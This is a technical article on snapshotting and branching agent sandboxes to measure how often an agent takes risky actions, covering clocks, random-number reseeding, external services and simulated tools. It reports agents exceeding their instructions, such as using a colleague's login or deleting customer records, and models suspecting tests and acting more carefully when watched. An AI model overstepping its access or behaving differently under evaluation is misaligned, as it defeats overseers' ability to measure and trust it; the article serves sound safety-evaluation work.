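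DeepSeek also saves the model's unfinished responses, one token at a time, so they can continue after an interruption. *DeepSeek-V4* points out that regenerating them from scratch would favour short responses, because longer ones are more likely to be interrupted.

The same bias can affect a test with branches. Suppose half the possible continuations are short and have a 90% chance of finishing without interruption, while the other half are long and have a 50% chance. If the tester restarts every interrupted branch from turn 36 until it finishes, 64% of the finished branches will be short. If the agent deletes records mainly in long continuations, the measured deletion rate will be too low. Saving each branch after every turn and resuming from the last save largely avoids this, since the bias can then arise only within a turn.

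### When branching is faster than running the task again

Let t be the time per turn, S the time to save and R the time to restore. For n continuations from turn k, fresh runs spend nkt on the first k turns. Branching runs those turns once, saves after each one and restores n times, which takes kt + kS + nR. Branching is therefore faster if

(n − 1)kt > kS + nR.

The table applies this to the billing tester's 200 continuations from turn 36, using the median of 3.34 seconds per turn that Wu and colleagues measured. It assumes the branches run one after another and no save overlaps with the model's response.

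| Method | Saving | 200 restores | Total time, including the agent's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 47 minutes |
| E2B | 39 s | 85 s | 49 minutes |
| CubeSandbox | 30 s | 129 s | 49 minutes |
| Copying files and re-executing commands | 0.3 s | 47 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 200 fresh runs | None | None | 7.4 hours |

These save and restore times come from searches at most 15 steps deep, so re-executing 36 turns of commands would probably take longer than the table suggests. The searches also didn't include the billing agent's database. Even at DeltaBox's slower restore time of 9.29 milliseconds, 200 restores would take less than two seconds, although a large database could add to that.

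For this test, choosing DeltaBox over E2B saves about two minutes out of 49. Whether the snapshot includes the database and the installed package matters much more. With E2B's times, branching would be faster than fresh runs even for two continuations from turn 1.

Slow saves can make branching slower than rerunning the task. Akewar and Ranjan pack the project's files and the conversation into an archive, which takes 4.38 seconds to save and 9.69 seconds to restore on average. A save takes longer than one of the billing agent's turns, so with only two continuations, rerunning the task would be quicker than saving after every turn. With 200 continuations, branching is faster from turn 3 onwards. If the tester knows in advance that they need turn 36, one save is enough, and branching is faster even for two continuations.

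Relying on these timings means assuming that a restored branch behaves like the original, which the experiments hardly tested. DeltaBox's main measurements used recorded model outputs, and its 61 correctness checks covered the file system. Guo and colleagues ran fixed sequences of tool operations without a model. For KLayout, another chip-design program, they confirmed that forked and freshly started copies gave the same results. DAPLab used live agents but compared only how many tasks they solved. None of these experiments checked whether an agent makes a particular choice, such as deleting records, as often in a restored sandbox as in one that had kept running.

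## Clocks, random numbers and identifiers after a restore

A restored sandbox may not behave like the original, even if the snapshot copied every file and every byte of memory. Time has passed since the snapshot was taken, and a branching test restores it many times. When the billing tester starts 200 branches, their clocks may be wrong, their programs may all draw the same "random" numbers, and every branch has the same network address and login token.

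According to the documentation of Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running small virtual machines, resuming one saved state more than once is insecure unless some mechanism ensures that values meant to be unique stay unique. In the one example it classes as secure, the original machine stops for good after the snapshot and a single copy resumes. The billing test resumes its snapshot more than once, so it doesn't match that example. Security matters less when the accounts are only for testing, but duplicated values can also distort the measured deletion rate.

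### Wall-clock time and elapsed time

A computer keeps several clocks. The wall clock gives the date and time of day, which programs use for log entries, certificates and anything else that other computers also timestamp. The monotonic clock counts up from an arbitrary starting point, and no program can set it. Programs use it to measure elapsed time. A third clock, boot time, works like the monotonic clock but also counts time the system spends suspended.

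The clocks are linked, as Orlenko (2026), in *How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications*, explains for virtual machines:

wall-clock time = monotonic time + offset.

Suppose the billing agent logs in at 10:00 on Monday and gets a token valid until 10:15. The tester takes a snapshot at 10:05 and restores it at 10:05 on Tuesday. By default, Firecracker resumes the machine with its wall clock set to the time of the snapshot. The token therefore appears to have ten minutes left inside the sandbox, but the payments service uses the actual time and rejects it as expired.

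An old clock can also make valid credentials fail, because some services require a signature that includes the current time. In *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension*, a thread on the forum of the hosting company Fly.io, a user reports that every request failed with a signature error until the clock caught up. Similarly, if the payments service renewed its certificate on Monday evening, a sandbox whose clock still reads Monday morning will reject the new certificate as not yet valid.

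The tester can correct the wall clock by changing the offset, which moves only the wall clock, or by advancing the monotonic clock, which moves both. If the monotonic clock is advanced, every timeout already running counts the missing day as elapsed time. For example, a database that closes connections after 30 idle minutes would immediately close an agent's connection that had been idle for two. Firecracker 1.16.0 fixed a bug that caused the monotonic clock to jump this way on some machines, but users can still request the jump with a setting.

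Orlenko's company, Prisma, runs customers' programs in Firecracker machines and corrects the wall clock of those that keep running. Its software reads the machine's clock, then the host computer's clock, then the machine's again, and shifts the machine's wall clock by the difference. The reading takes microseconds and needs no network, so a tester could do the same right after a restore. Ordinary drift is negligible compared with the clock error after a restore. Prisma measured drift of 13.75 milliseconds per hour, which comes to about 10 milliseconds over the 45 minutes it takes to run the 200 branches one after another.

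Correcting the clock also has side effects. The agent may notice that the token has expired and log in again, which was unnecessary at turn 37 of the original run. A billing job scheduled for midnight may run late or not at all, depending on the scheduler. The context still contains Monday's timestamps, so files that the agent edited a minute earlier in the run now appear to be a day old.

A jump in the clock might also affect the model's judgment. If the agent checks the date and finds that a day has passed since its last command, it might suspect a test or become more careful about deleting anything. A tester could check whether this happens by comparing branches with and without the jump.

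### Shifting or faking the time

Containers have the opposite default because they share the host's Linux kernel and wall clock. A container that CRIU restores on Tuesday has Tuesday's date at once. Its monotonic clock can jump, however, because that clock differs from one host to another. Suppose the tester takes a snapshot when the monotonic clock is at 90,000 seconds, and the database is due to write its data to disk at 90,010. If the tester restores the snapshot on a host whose clock is at 3,600, the database will wait about 24 hours instead of 10 seconds.

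For this case, Linux has time namespaces, which add a fixed offset (here, 86,400 seconds) to the monotonic and boot-time clocks for a group of programs. The tester has to set the offset before the first program enters the namespace, according to the Linux man-pages' *time_namespaces(7)*. Time namespaces don't change the wall clock. The Linux kernel's *ns* commit, which introduced them, argues that separate wall clocks would add complexity and a "massive overhead" for doubtful value.

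A tester can give programs in a container an earlier date by loading a small library ahead of the system's standard one. The small library intercepts requests to the standard library for the time and returns a false one. Programs that call the kernel directly still get the real date, and the kernel stamps new files with it. A build tool using the false date may then find files dated in the future and rebuild the wrong ones.

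A virtual clock replaces real time, and the software that runs the sandbox controls how fast it advances. The software can stop the clock while the model writes a response, or skip ahead when every program is asleep. This works well offline, but it can break communication with a real server. Suppose a program waits up to 30 seconds for the payments service. If nothing else in the sandbox is running, the virtual clock may skip to the end of the wait, and the request will time out before one real second has passed.

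An offline branch can therefore keep Monday's clock, which most closely matches the original run. A branch that contacts a live server usually needs the real time, so the tester has to deal with the expired token.

### Two hundred copies of one random-number generator

The model's sampler runs on the inference server, where the tester can often give each branch a new seed. But programs in the sandbox have their own random-number generators, and a snapshot that includes memory copies the generators' state. Brooker (2022) points out that software generators in cloned machines produce the same stream of numbers unless something reseeds them. Generators built into the processor don't have this problem.

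Suppose the agent leaves a Python session open and uses its random number generator at turn 37 to choose 50 customers to check for duplicates. All 200 branches will choose the same 50. If half of the possible selections include a confusing record that gives the agent a 6% chance of deleting customers, and the other half carry no risk, the true deletion rate is 3%. But the rate measured across the 200 branches will be either about 6% or zero.

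Let R be the generator's state, p(R) the chance of a deletion given that state, and n the number of branches. If the branches share R, the variance of the measured rate is

Var(p(R)) + E[p(R)(1 − p(R))] / n,

where E is the average over all possible states. Only the second term shrinks as the tester adds branches. In this example, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if every branch had its own R. The 200 branches are about as informative as 28 independent ones.

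*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper about Amazon's cloud service Lambda, describes several other consequences. Programs often wait a random time before retrying a failed request, so that they don't all retry together. Clones with the same generator state wait the same time, so 200 branches could call the payments service at once. Secrets also become predictable, because a password generated in one branch may be the same in all the others. Some common encryption methods fail if a program reuses a key with the same initialization value, a number meant to differ for each message.

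### How a restored machine gets new random numbers

The Linux kernel has a random-number generator that any program can use. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, a restored machine repeats its earlier sequence of random numbers until fresh randomness arrives. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, however, states that clones don't get identical results, because the kernel mixes timer readings and, where available, the processor's random numbers into its output. It leaves open whether the results differ enough for security, and recommends reseeding the generator.

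The kernel has to detect a restore so that it can reseed its random number generator. It can do this using the virtual-machine generation identifier (VMGenID), a random 128-bit number that the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) places in the machine's memory. The UAPI Group's specification, *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, requires a new number after a restore or a clone, but not after a pause, a reboot or a move to another host, because those leave only one copy of the machine. Since version 5.18, Linux has mixed the new number into its generator and reseeded immediately.

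A program could still draw a random number between the moment the machine resumes and the moment the kernel reseeds. Linux 6.8 added a notification when reseeding is complete, so a tester can hold back turn 37 until then. Chalios's *docs*, an early 2026 update to Firecracker's manual, describes a newer device, VMClock, with a counter that has already changed when the machine's processors resume. At that time the standard Linux kernel still needed patches to support it. VMClock also reports clock disruptions separately from that counter, because a machine cloned on its own host can have an accurate clock but no longer be unique, as the UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock* explains.

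None of this automatically resets random number generators that programs keep in their own memory, such as the one in the Python session. AWS's *Working with snapshots* recommends cryptographic generators that read from the kernel. It also describes a hook that runs when a new copy starts and can reset anything that should be unique. A tester could use such a hook to reseed the Python session. Google Cloud lists branching among the uses of its agent sandbox snapshots, but its page on managing them has no advice on random numbers or clocks.

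VMGenID also doesn't detect when a program forks inside a virtual machine, which is how DeltaBox creates its fast branches. Since 2017, Linux has let a random number generator mark part of its memory to be zeroed in a forked copy, so the copy can check for zeros and reseed. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* proposes the same mechanism for suspended machines. In its tests, this check made a simple counter 13 times slower but didn't measurably slow a real cryptographic generator.

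Reseeding can't change numbers that a program has already drawn. Suppose that at turn 36 the agent prepares a refund and gives it a random identifier, so that sending it twice by accident won't pay the customer twice. If all 200 branches then send that refund, the payments service may treat their requests as one, issuing a refund for the first and returning the same result to the other 199.

But a tester shouldn't replace every saved random value. The context may quote the refund's identifier, and a different one in the sandbox would contradict it. Some programs also fix their seed to make a calculation repeatable, and the original run would have continued that sequence. The branches need new values only for draws that were still open to chance at the end of turn 36.

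### One identity in 200 places

A single restored copy often needs to keep its old identifiers. The billing database, for example, may have written its process identifier (PID), the number Linux uses for a running program, to a file that prevents a second server from starting. CRIU restores programs with their old PIDs, so the file stays correct. But *CRIU and the PID dance* explains that the restore fails if another program already has one of those PIDs. Giving each branch its own PID namespace, with separate numbering, avoids this conflict.

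Other identifiers change even in a single restore. CRIU's *What can change after C/R* lists program start times, network socket numbers and various usage counters. Some software identifies a program by both its process identifier and its start time, so after a restore it could wrongly conclude that the program had been replaced.

CRIU can restore an open network connection only if the same network address is available, and it keeps the connection locked between the save and the restore. This can work for one copy but, as with forked programs, 200 copies can't share one connection. If the connection is encrypted, the copies also share its session key and may each use it with the same initialization value.

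Clones of a whole machine conflict as soon as they share a network. VMware notes that the first clone of a frozen machine may work normally, because the original is no longer active, but a second clone brings a duplicate host name and duplicate network addresses. Someone who tests only one restore could therefore miss the problem. Firecracker puts each clone in its own network namespace and translates addresses at the boundary, so programs in every branch keep the address they expect while each branch has a different address on the outside network.

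Even with address translation, all 200 branches use the same login token, so the payments service may count their requests towards a single limit. If one branch logs out, the token may stop working for the rest. Giving each branch its own test account would avoid these problems, but the tester would have to replace the token and any account number in the database. If the context mentions the old account, the replacement creates another mismatch.

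### Controlling time and chance from the start

In deterministic execution, the tester controls the clock, the random numbers and the order in which programs take turns on the processor throughout the run, rather than repairing the clock and random numbers after a restore. The same starting state and inputs then always lead to the same result.

Record-and-replay debuggers such as rr do this for a single past run, since the inputs they record include clock readings and random numbers from the kernel. rr keeps threads in order by running only one at a time. It locates each interruption by counting certain processor events, then interrupts the program at the same count during playback. O'Callahan and colleagues report low overhead for programs that do little in parallel. But a program that would normally keep four cores busy can take about four times as long just because its threads take turns.

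A deterministic hypervisor extends this control to a whole virtual machine and doesn't need a recording of everything inside it. It can calculate the time from the amount of work done:

virtual time = starting time + (instructions executed × time per instruction).

If the hypervisor counts one nanosecond per instruction, a billion instructions always take one virtual second, even on a busy host. It also generates the machine's random numbers from a chosen seed and delivers interrupts at fixed instruction counts. The tester can restore turn 36 with a new seed for each branch, then repeat any branch exactly by reusing its seed. As with rr, running everything on one core is the simplest way to keep the order of events the same, and it slows parallel programs just as much.

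For an agent, the model's responses are inputs from outside the machine. To repeat a branch, the tester has to play back the recorded responses or regenerate them with repeatable inference, and deliver each one at the same virtual time. If a response arrives half a second later, the sandbox could be in a different state.

Crab, DeltaBox and SPROUT restore saved state and then let the sandbox's programs run in real time, without making execution deterministic. That is enough to estimate a deletion rate if the tester corrects the clocks and reseeds the random number generators. Deterministic execution would be more useful for investigating one of the branches that deleted records, especially if a race between two programs caused the deletion. It can't control the payments service, though, so the tester would have to record that service's responses or replace the service with a simulation.

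## Live services outside the sandbox

A snapshot can copy only the machines a tester controls. The billing agent's payments service runs on another company's computers, so restoring the run to the end of turn 36 leaves that service in its current state, including any changes earlier branches made. Testers can replace such services with something they can reset: recorded responses, a copy of the application on their own machines, a database that can branch, or a language model that writes the service's replies. Each substitute handles some requests well and others badly or not at all.

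### Three kinds of outside state

Agents use some services, such as a search engine or a list of exchange rates, only to read data. Branches can't damage these services, but the data changes over time. If the original run had gone on to look up the euro at turn 38, it might have got $1.08. A branch that runs a month later might get $1.12 and calculate different invoice totals.

Services can also disappear. ToolBench, a benchmark of how well models use tools, relies on many public web APIs. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that only 44.4% of test calls to those APIs succeeded. Most of the failing APIs were no longer available, and some refused authorisation. When Guo and colleagues repeated ToolBench's published tests with the same models, the models scored noticeably lower than before.

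Other services let the agent act outside the sandbox, for example by sending an email or making a payment. Restoring the sandbox doesn't undo these actions.

The third kind of outside state is a session, in which the server keeps its own record of a series of requests. Suppose the billing agent opened a batch of corrections on the payments service at turn 35 and saved the batch number in a file. The snapshot includes the number, but the batch is on the server. If the first branch submits the batch, the other 199 branches restore the number of a batch that is no longer open. Logins have the same problem, even before the token expires. DAPLab gives the example of an agent that logs in to a staging service (a private copy of a product for testing) before it branches.

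One service can involve all three kinds. The billing agent reads balances from the payments service, issues credits through it and depends on its record of the login.

### What 200 branches do to one service

Suppose a customer was overcharged $50. At turn 37 the agent checks the customer's account, and in 60% of its possible continuations it then issues a $50 credit.

If all 200 branches run at once, they may all check the account before any credit appears. About 120 of them then issue the $50 credit, and a customer who was owed $50 gets about $6,000. If the agent also emails an apology with each credit, the customer gets about 120 emails.

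Running the branches one after another causes a different problem, because the first credit is visible to every later branch. The chance that at least one of the first five branches issues a credit is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, so at least 195 of the 200 branches will almost certainly find a credit that isn't in their own history. These branches are no longer faithful to the original run, since the agent will treat the problem as solved in some and may cancel the credit as a mistake in others.

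A test version of the payments service avoids real payments, but it still records the credit, like the live one. Separate test accounts would keep the branches apart, but the tester would first have to bring all 200 accounts to the original account's state after turn 36. Undoing each branch's changes before the next starts, as the system in *Planarian* does for database requests, wouldn't work for an email.

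### Recorded responses

A tester can replay a single service while the rest of the branch runs live. A proxy looks up each request to that service in a log and returns the recorded response, so the request doesn't send a real payment or message.

The program has to decide when two requests count as the same. Comparing every byte is too strict, because requests often contain the current time or a random identifier. The tester can tell the program to ignore those fields, but ignoring too many can make it return the wrong response. For example, if it ignored the account number, it could return one customer's balance in response to a request for another's.

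StableToolBench, which Guo and colleagues built to replace the unreliable APIs in ToolBench, gives the agent a stored response when its call matches a stored one in tool category, tool, API name and arguments. Otherwise it calls the real API, and if that fails, a language model generates a response from the API's documentation and up to five stored examples. The system saves the new response, whether real or generated, so that later runs get the same one.

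How often a request finds a match depends on which runs filled the log. Guo and colleagues tested this with three versions of their log. The log already contained calls from published runs of agents based on older models.

| Stored responses | Requests matched, older models | Requests matched, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| 28,388 | 12% | 11–12% |
| 151,152 | 35–36% | 35% |
| 164,980 | 97% | 76–91% |

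The last 13,828 responses raised the share of matches from about 36% to 97% for the older models. Most of those responses probably came from agents attempting the same tasks, which suggests that a log's size matters less than whether similar agents have already done the same work.

Even a high match rate leaves many branches incomplete. If a branch makes five requests and each independently has a 97% chance of a match, all five match in about 86% of branches. At 76% per request, that share falls to about 25%.

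The billing tester would usually have a much smaller log, containing only what the original run did. This seriously limits branching, which is meant to show what else the agent might have done. If the original run never issued a credit, the log has no response to a request for one. The software that Luan and colleagues used for web tasks stops a replay when a request doesn't match the log. A tester who used it for whole branches and discarded the stopped ones would see no credits issued, even if the agent often tried to issue them.

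Counting the attempt is better, since the agent has already made its choice when it sends the request. But some branches will stop earlier, at a harmless request such as a search for a different customer. If 4 of 200 branches stop at an unwanted credit and 100 stop at something harmless, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% (4 in 200) to 52% (104 in 200).

Recorded responses also don't reflect changes made in a branch. Suppose the log contains a balance of $120 from turn 38 of the original run. A branch issues a $50 credit, checks the balance and gets the recorded $120. The agent may conclude that the credit failed and issue another. The program could reuse a response only when all earlier changes match as well as the current request, but then even fewer requests would have a match.

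Recorded responses suit information that the agent can read but not change. StableToolBench calls the real API when it has no recorded response, which is also sensible for these requests. For a payments service, the tester would have to turn this fallback off, because otherwise the first credit request without a recorded response would go to the real service.

### Self-hosted replicas

A tester who runs a copy of the whole application can let the agent do anything the application allows. *SaaS-Bench*, the source of the staff grievance example, works this way. Shi and colleagues chose open-source applications with real logins, databases and business rules, and packaged them in Docker containers. The agent uses the applications through a browser. The software versions, configuration files, starting data and startup scripts are held constant.

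Resetting the applications before each run only returns them to their starting state. To branch from turn 36, the tester also has to save the state of every application as of that turn, matching the sandbox snapshot. This is possible because the applications now run on the tester's own machines.

Each branch also needs its own copy of every application it uses. Half of the tasks in *SaaS-Bench* involve three applications, so running 200 branches of such a task at once would need 600 copies. The tester can run fewer branches at a time, but the test will take longer.

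Replicas differ from real services mainly in their data and their users. Shi and colleagues imported public data where they could find it and had language models invent the rest. Domain experts reviewed the result. Their review should catch absurd records, but it can't add the odd cases that build up over years of real use. A replica also usually has no other people working in it. If the agent deletes a record that a colleague is editing, the live application might show a warning that never appears in the replica.

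The largest limit is that some services aren't available to install. The tester can install an open-source accounting package, but not the payments company's own system or its links to banks. An open-source substitute would give the agent different pages and error messages, so an agent switched to it at turn 37, after 36 turns with the original service, would notice immediately. The substitute therefore has to be in place from the first turn.

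### Branchable databases

A service's data is often the part that matters. Suppose the customer records are in a 100 GB table on a company server, outside the sandbox. Copying the table for every branch would be slow, but databases can use the same copy-on-write technique that lets sandbox snapshots share unchanged files.

*Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MatrixOne database branches a table without copying its data. MatrixOne never edits stored data in place. New and changed rows go into new files, and a deletion adds a marker that hides the old row. A version of a table is therefore little more than a list of files, and creating a branch means copying that list. If one of 200 branches deletes a customer, the database adds a marker that only that branch uses, so the other 199 still find the customer.

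Creating a branch of a 100 GB test table took 0.20 seconds and 314 KB of storage. A full copy took 115 seconds and 34 GB, which is less than 100 GB because the database compresses its data. At those rates, 200 branches would take 40 seconds and 63 MB, while 200 full copies would take more than six hours and 6.8 TB. Each branch then needs extra storage only for the data it changes.

MatrixOne can also list the rows that differ between two versions. With 1,000 changed rows, this took 0.19 seconds, compared with 316 seconds for an ordinary query that reads both tables in full. The billing tester could use this list to see which customers each branch deleted, without relying on the agent's account.

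Other databases share data in different ways. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, compare several:

- Neon keeps a log of every change, and a branch is a marked position in that log. When a branch reads a page of data, Neon may have to rebuild it from the log.
- Dolt splits tables into chunks and arranges them in a tree. A branch is a pointer to the top of the tree, so creating one is almost instant, but every read has to work its way down.
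- Xata and Tiger share disk blocks underneath an ordinary PostgreSQL database. The database doesn't know that it is a branch, and needs a new server process each time.

Ang and colleagues tested these systems on five workloads modelled on what agents do, allowing two hours for each. No system completed all five. In the workload that resembles the billing test, 1,000 workers each start a branch from the same state, make 50 changes, run a query and discard the branch. Neon's hosted service finished 348 of the 1,000, partly because it gives each branch its own server and allows only 20 live branches at once. Under that limit, the billing tester would have to run the 200 branches in at least ten groups. Dolt didn't finish either, because its reads became extremely slow as branches and changes accumulated. In a smaller version of the tests, some reads took thousands of times as long in Dolt as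 in Neon.

Ordinary PostgreSQL did complete that workload by using transactions, which group several changes so that the database can cancel them all together. The tester must be able to wrap the whole branch in one transaction and cancel it at the end, so this method would fail if a billing agent disconnected or made its own changes permanent.

Gou and colleagues ran a later version of the same workload, with about 47 million rows. MatrixOne finished in 400 seconds, while Dolt didn't finish within two hours. With ten times as much data, MatrixOne took 600 seconds, most of it spent on the agents' queries, which all compete for the same processors. Most of the researchers work for the company that develops MatrixOne, and they didn't test Neon. Independent confirmation would be useful, because *Agentic Data Environments*, by the BranchBench group, still concludes that current branchable databases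 can't support this kind of work, though that group didn't test MatrixOne.

A database branch restores only the data. If the billing application keeps recent balances in its own memory, those balances may come from a different moment than the rows in the branch. The tester also has to connect each restored sandbox to the right branch, since the snapshot contains the address of the original database. The payments company won't let a tester branch its database, so this method works only for data held by the tester's own organisation.

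### Services written by a language model

A language model can stand in for any service, even one the tester can't copy, by reading the agent's requests and writing replies. No payment or message leaves the test. The simulated service's state is the text of the conversation so far, which the tester can save and restore exactly.

Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave, uses this method. Anthropic released it in October 2025, and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it. Anthropic says it has used Petri in the safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the UK's AI Security Institute relied on it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

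Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* outlines a test in which one model, the auditor, gets a short description of a situation to create. The auditor writes the system message and the user's messages for the model under test, called the target, and invents the target's tools. When the target calls a tool, the auditor writes the result, and no code runs. At the end, a third model reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

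The auditor can also roll the conversation back to a chosen point, which removes every later message from the target's history, according to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri.tools*. The target then continues with exactly the context it had at that point, and there is no database or login to restore.

However, the auditor remembers the branches it has abandoned. This is useful for finding a weakness, because the auditor can try a gentler request after a refusal. One of the example instructions is to roll back freely whenever the target declines. But the auditor's memory makes the branches unsuitable for estimating a rate. If the auditor learns from the first 20 branches which wording leads the billing agent to delete records, that knowledge will raise the deletion rate in the next 20. To get independent branches, the tester would have to restore the auditor's context as well as the target's.

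Even with both contexts restored, the simulator can invent different facts in different branches. The real payments service has one balance for each customer, but if nobody asked for a customer's balance in the first 36 turns, the simulator may invent $120 in one branch and $75 in another. The measured deletion rate is then an average over invented situations, and the tester can't tell how close it is to the rate in the real situation. Testers can reduce this problem by writing down the relevant facts before branching and giving every branch the same list.

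### How well models keep track of a simulated service

A simulator also has to keep track of the effects of each request. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models do this. Each model received a tool call, the tool's code and the complete state of a small simulated service. It had to predict the reply and every change to the state, and a program checked both predictions by running the code.

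The models correctly left the state alone in 99% to 100% of calls that changed nothing, but got the new state completely right in only 10% to 23% of calls that changed something. They succeeded on 22% to 50% of calls with one or two changes and 9% to 18% of calls with three to six. In the billing task, deleting a customer might remove a record, close two invoices and add a line to a log, for a total of four changes.

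The simulator often returned a correct reply but left its state wrong. For four of the models, this happened in 50% to 64% of the failures on calls with three or more changes. For example, the agent sees "customer deleted" and carries on, but the simulator still has the invoices open. The contradiction appears only if a later request involves the invoices.

A tester would probably get better results than these today, because the models ran without extended reasoning and the check required an exact match, even on values no model could have predicted, such as the time of the change. However, the models were given the complete state and the code. The payments service's code is secret, so a simulator of it would also have to guess the rules.

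Keeping the state in a separate record helps. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a system in which one model updates a written record of the state after each step and another reads it to write tool results. The system produced unsupported tool results at a rate of 1.3%, or 3.6% when a weaker model kept the record. People checked 50 of the updates and found 92% correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 66% of branches with five updates would have all five correct.

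*Gecko* (2026) also gives its simulator a summary of earlier effects, and measures how the remaining errors affect the final grade. A model acting as judge recognised 96.7% of successful attempts with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised failures equally well in both cases. The drop of 5.4 percentage points may be acceptable when an agent is only rehearsing a task, but it is larger than the 3% deletion rate in the billing example.

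Another approach is to train a model to imitate real services. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), the successor to StableToolBench, trains one on more than 7,000 real APIs, then further on about 110,000 stored calls. This should make individual replies more accurate, but it doesn't by itself ensure that later replies reflect earlier changes, such as the deletion of a customer.

Where possible, ordinary code should store the state. In the billing test, a short program could keep the list of accounts and credits, and the model would supply only the wording of the replies. Petri has a limited version of this for files. The auditor can run a real search in a folder and send the results, or pass on a real file with optional edits, instead of inventing its contents.

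### Whether the agent notices

An agent may behave differently if a simulated service looks fake. If the billing agent suspects a test, it may be more careful with customer records than it would be in real use, making the measured deletion rate too low.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured how realistic Petri's transcripts look. They showed a copy of the target model one transcript from Petri and one from actual use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose Petri's about half the time. The target models chose ordinary Petri transcripts in only 1% to 14% of comparisons, depending on the model.

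Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the auditor draft four versions of each action and revise each version twice after criticism from a copy of the target. Another copy picked the most realistic version. This raised the share to between 6% and 26%, but it took about as much compute as running the ordinary auditor for 235 turns instead of 30. It also made the auditor drift away from the situation it was supposed to create. The researchers turned rollback off for their main tests to simplify measurement, so the results come from single conversations, not branches.

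An add-on called DISH runs the target in a real coding harness, with its usual instructions and tool descriptions, while the auditor still writes the tool results. In coding tests, this raised the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%. The other four models still preferred the real transcript at least 97% of the time. Using both methods together worked better than either alone.

Starting from a real run may help more. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code partway through and had an auditor write the user's messages and the tool results from there. A billing tester would do nearly the same thing with a simulated payments service after turn 36.

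Lim and Neo continued each session with three models and three situations designed to tempt the agent to exceed its instructions, which produced 900 continuations. They compared a sample of 90 with other real sessions. The continuations won 42% of the comparisons, and the real sessions they came from won 43%. Situations that the same kind of auditor built from scratch won 29%. These percentages can't be compared with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, because the two studies used different judges and different real transcripts.

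The model raised the possibility that it was in a test in 5 of the 900 continuations, compared with 1 of 100 unaltered sessions. In one continuation, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". Models may have suspected a test in other continuations without writing it down.

The measured rates also depended partly on what the auditor let the agent find. In one situation, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's was available, and the models used the colleague's login in 1% to 6% of continuations. But in several runs the auditor never let the agent come across that login, so the agent had no chance to misuse it. Lim and Neo also didn't restore any sandbox, so the auditor had only the text of the session and had to invent the contents of files it hadn't seen. Later work could add the repositories' saved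 states.

### Comparing the substitutes

| Substitute | Requests it can answer | How exactly it restores | Main differences from the real service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded responses | Only those that match the log | Identical replies every time | Replies ignore changes made by the branch |
| Self-hosted replica | Anything the application supports | As exactly as the snapshot of the replica | Partly invented data, no other users, and no closed services |
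| Branchable database | Any query or change to the data | The data exactly, but not the programs using it | Covers only the data |
| Language model | Any request | The text exactly, if the tester also restores the simulator's context | Possible contradictions, invented facts and signs of a test |

The billing tester can combine these methods. Exchange rates can come from a recording, because the agent can't change them. Customer records on a company server belong in a branchable database, which gives each branch real data and an exact list of what it deleted. The payments service is the hardest part, since no copy of it exists outside the company that runs it. The best available substitute is probably a small program that keeps the accounts, with a language model writing the replies. It should be in place from turn 1 so that the service doesn't change at turn 37.

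## Testing a branch and counting its results

A tester can check a restored sandbox in two ways. One is to replay the commands that the original run gave next and compare their outputs with the record. This takes little compute but leaves out the model. The other is to let the model continue both the original run and a restored copy, for many prefixes, and compare how often each outcome occurs. This includes the model but needs hundreds or thousands of pairs to detect a small difference. Even when the sandbox is restored perfectly, branches from one prefix aren't independent, because they share the same earlier events. In the example below, 1,000 branches from 100 prefixes give only about as much information as 183 separate runs.

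### Playing back the next commands

Suppose the original billing run finished all 40 turns. The tester restores the snapshot from the end of turn 36, runs the recorded commands from turns 37 to 40 and compares each output with the recorded one. Since the test doesn't call the model, a mismatch must come from the sandbox or from something it communicates with. If the database server is off, for example, the first query will fail.

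Replayed output can differ from the record for harmless reasons, such as a new timestamp, so the comparison has to ignore those differences. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart coding agents from many points in failed runs. They rebuild each run by re-executing its commands and save the container at intervals. To reach a step between two saves, they restore the earlier save and replay the commands from there. After every command, they compare the output, return code and changed files with the record, using 26 rules to mask values such as timestamps and temporary paths. Of 94 runs, 70 passed, and the others printed values that vary from one execution to the next.

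Discarding the runs that fail, as Shen and colleagues do, leaves fewer tasks that depend on time or chance in the sample, so the results may not apply to those tasks. Masking too much is also risky. *ControlScope* (2026) requires everything except clock readings to match before it starts a branch, and it records the raw clock differences. In *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of when guidance reaches coding agents, four outputs varied because programs were retrying a blocked network connection. A narrower check of exit codes and source file fingerprints still matched, but the fingerprints cover only Python files, so the same check would not detect a missing row in the billing database.

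A single playback tests only the commands that the original run used. Each run's recorded ending is a random draw from the continuations possible after its prefix, so across many prefixes, the share of playbacks with a mismatch estimates the probability that an original continuation would expose a difference in the restored sandbox. By the earlier argument about what later commands can observe, the error in any failure rate can't be larger than that probability, provided the model and outside services behave as before.

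If n independent prefixes give no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 300 prefixes, the limit is 1%, so the overall deletion rate would be wrong by at most one percentage point. This limit applies to the average over prefixes like those tested, not to any particular snapshot.

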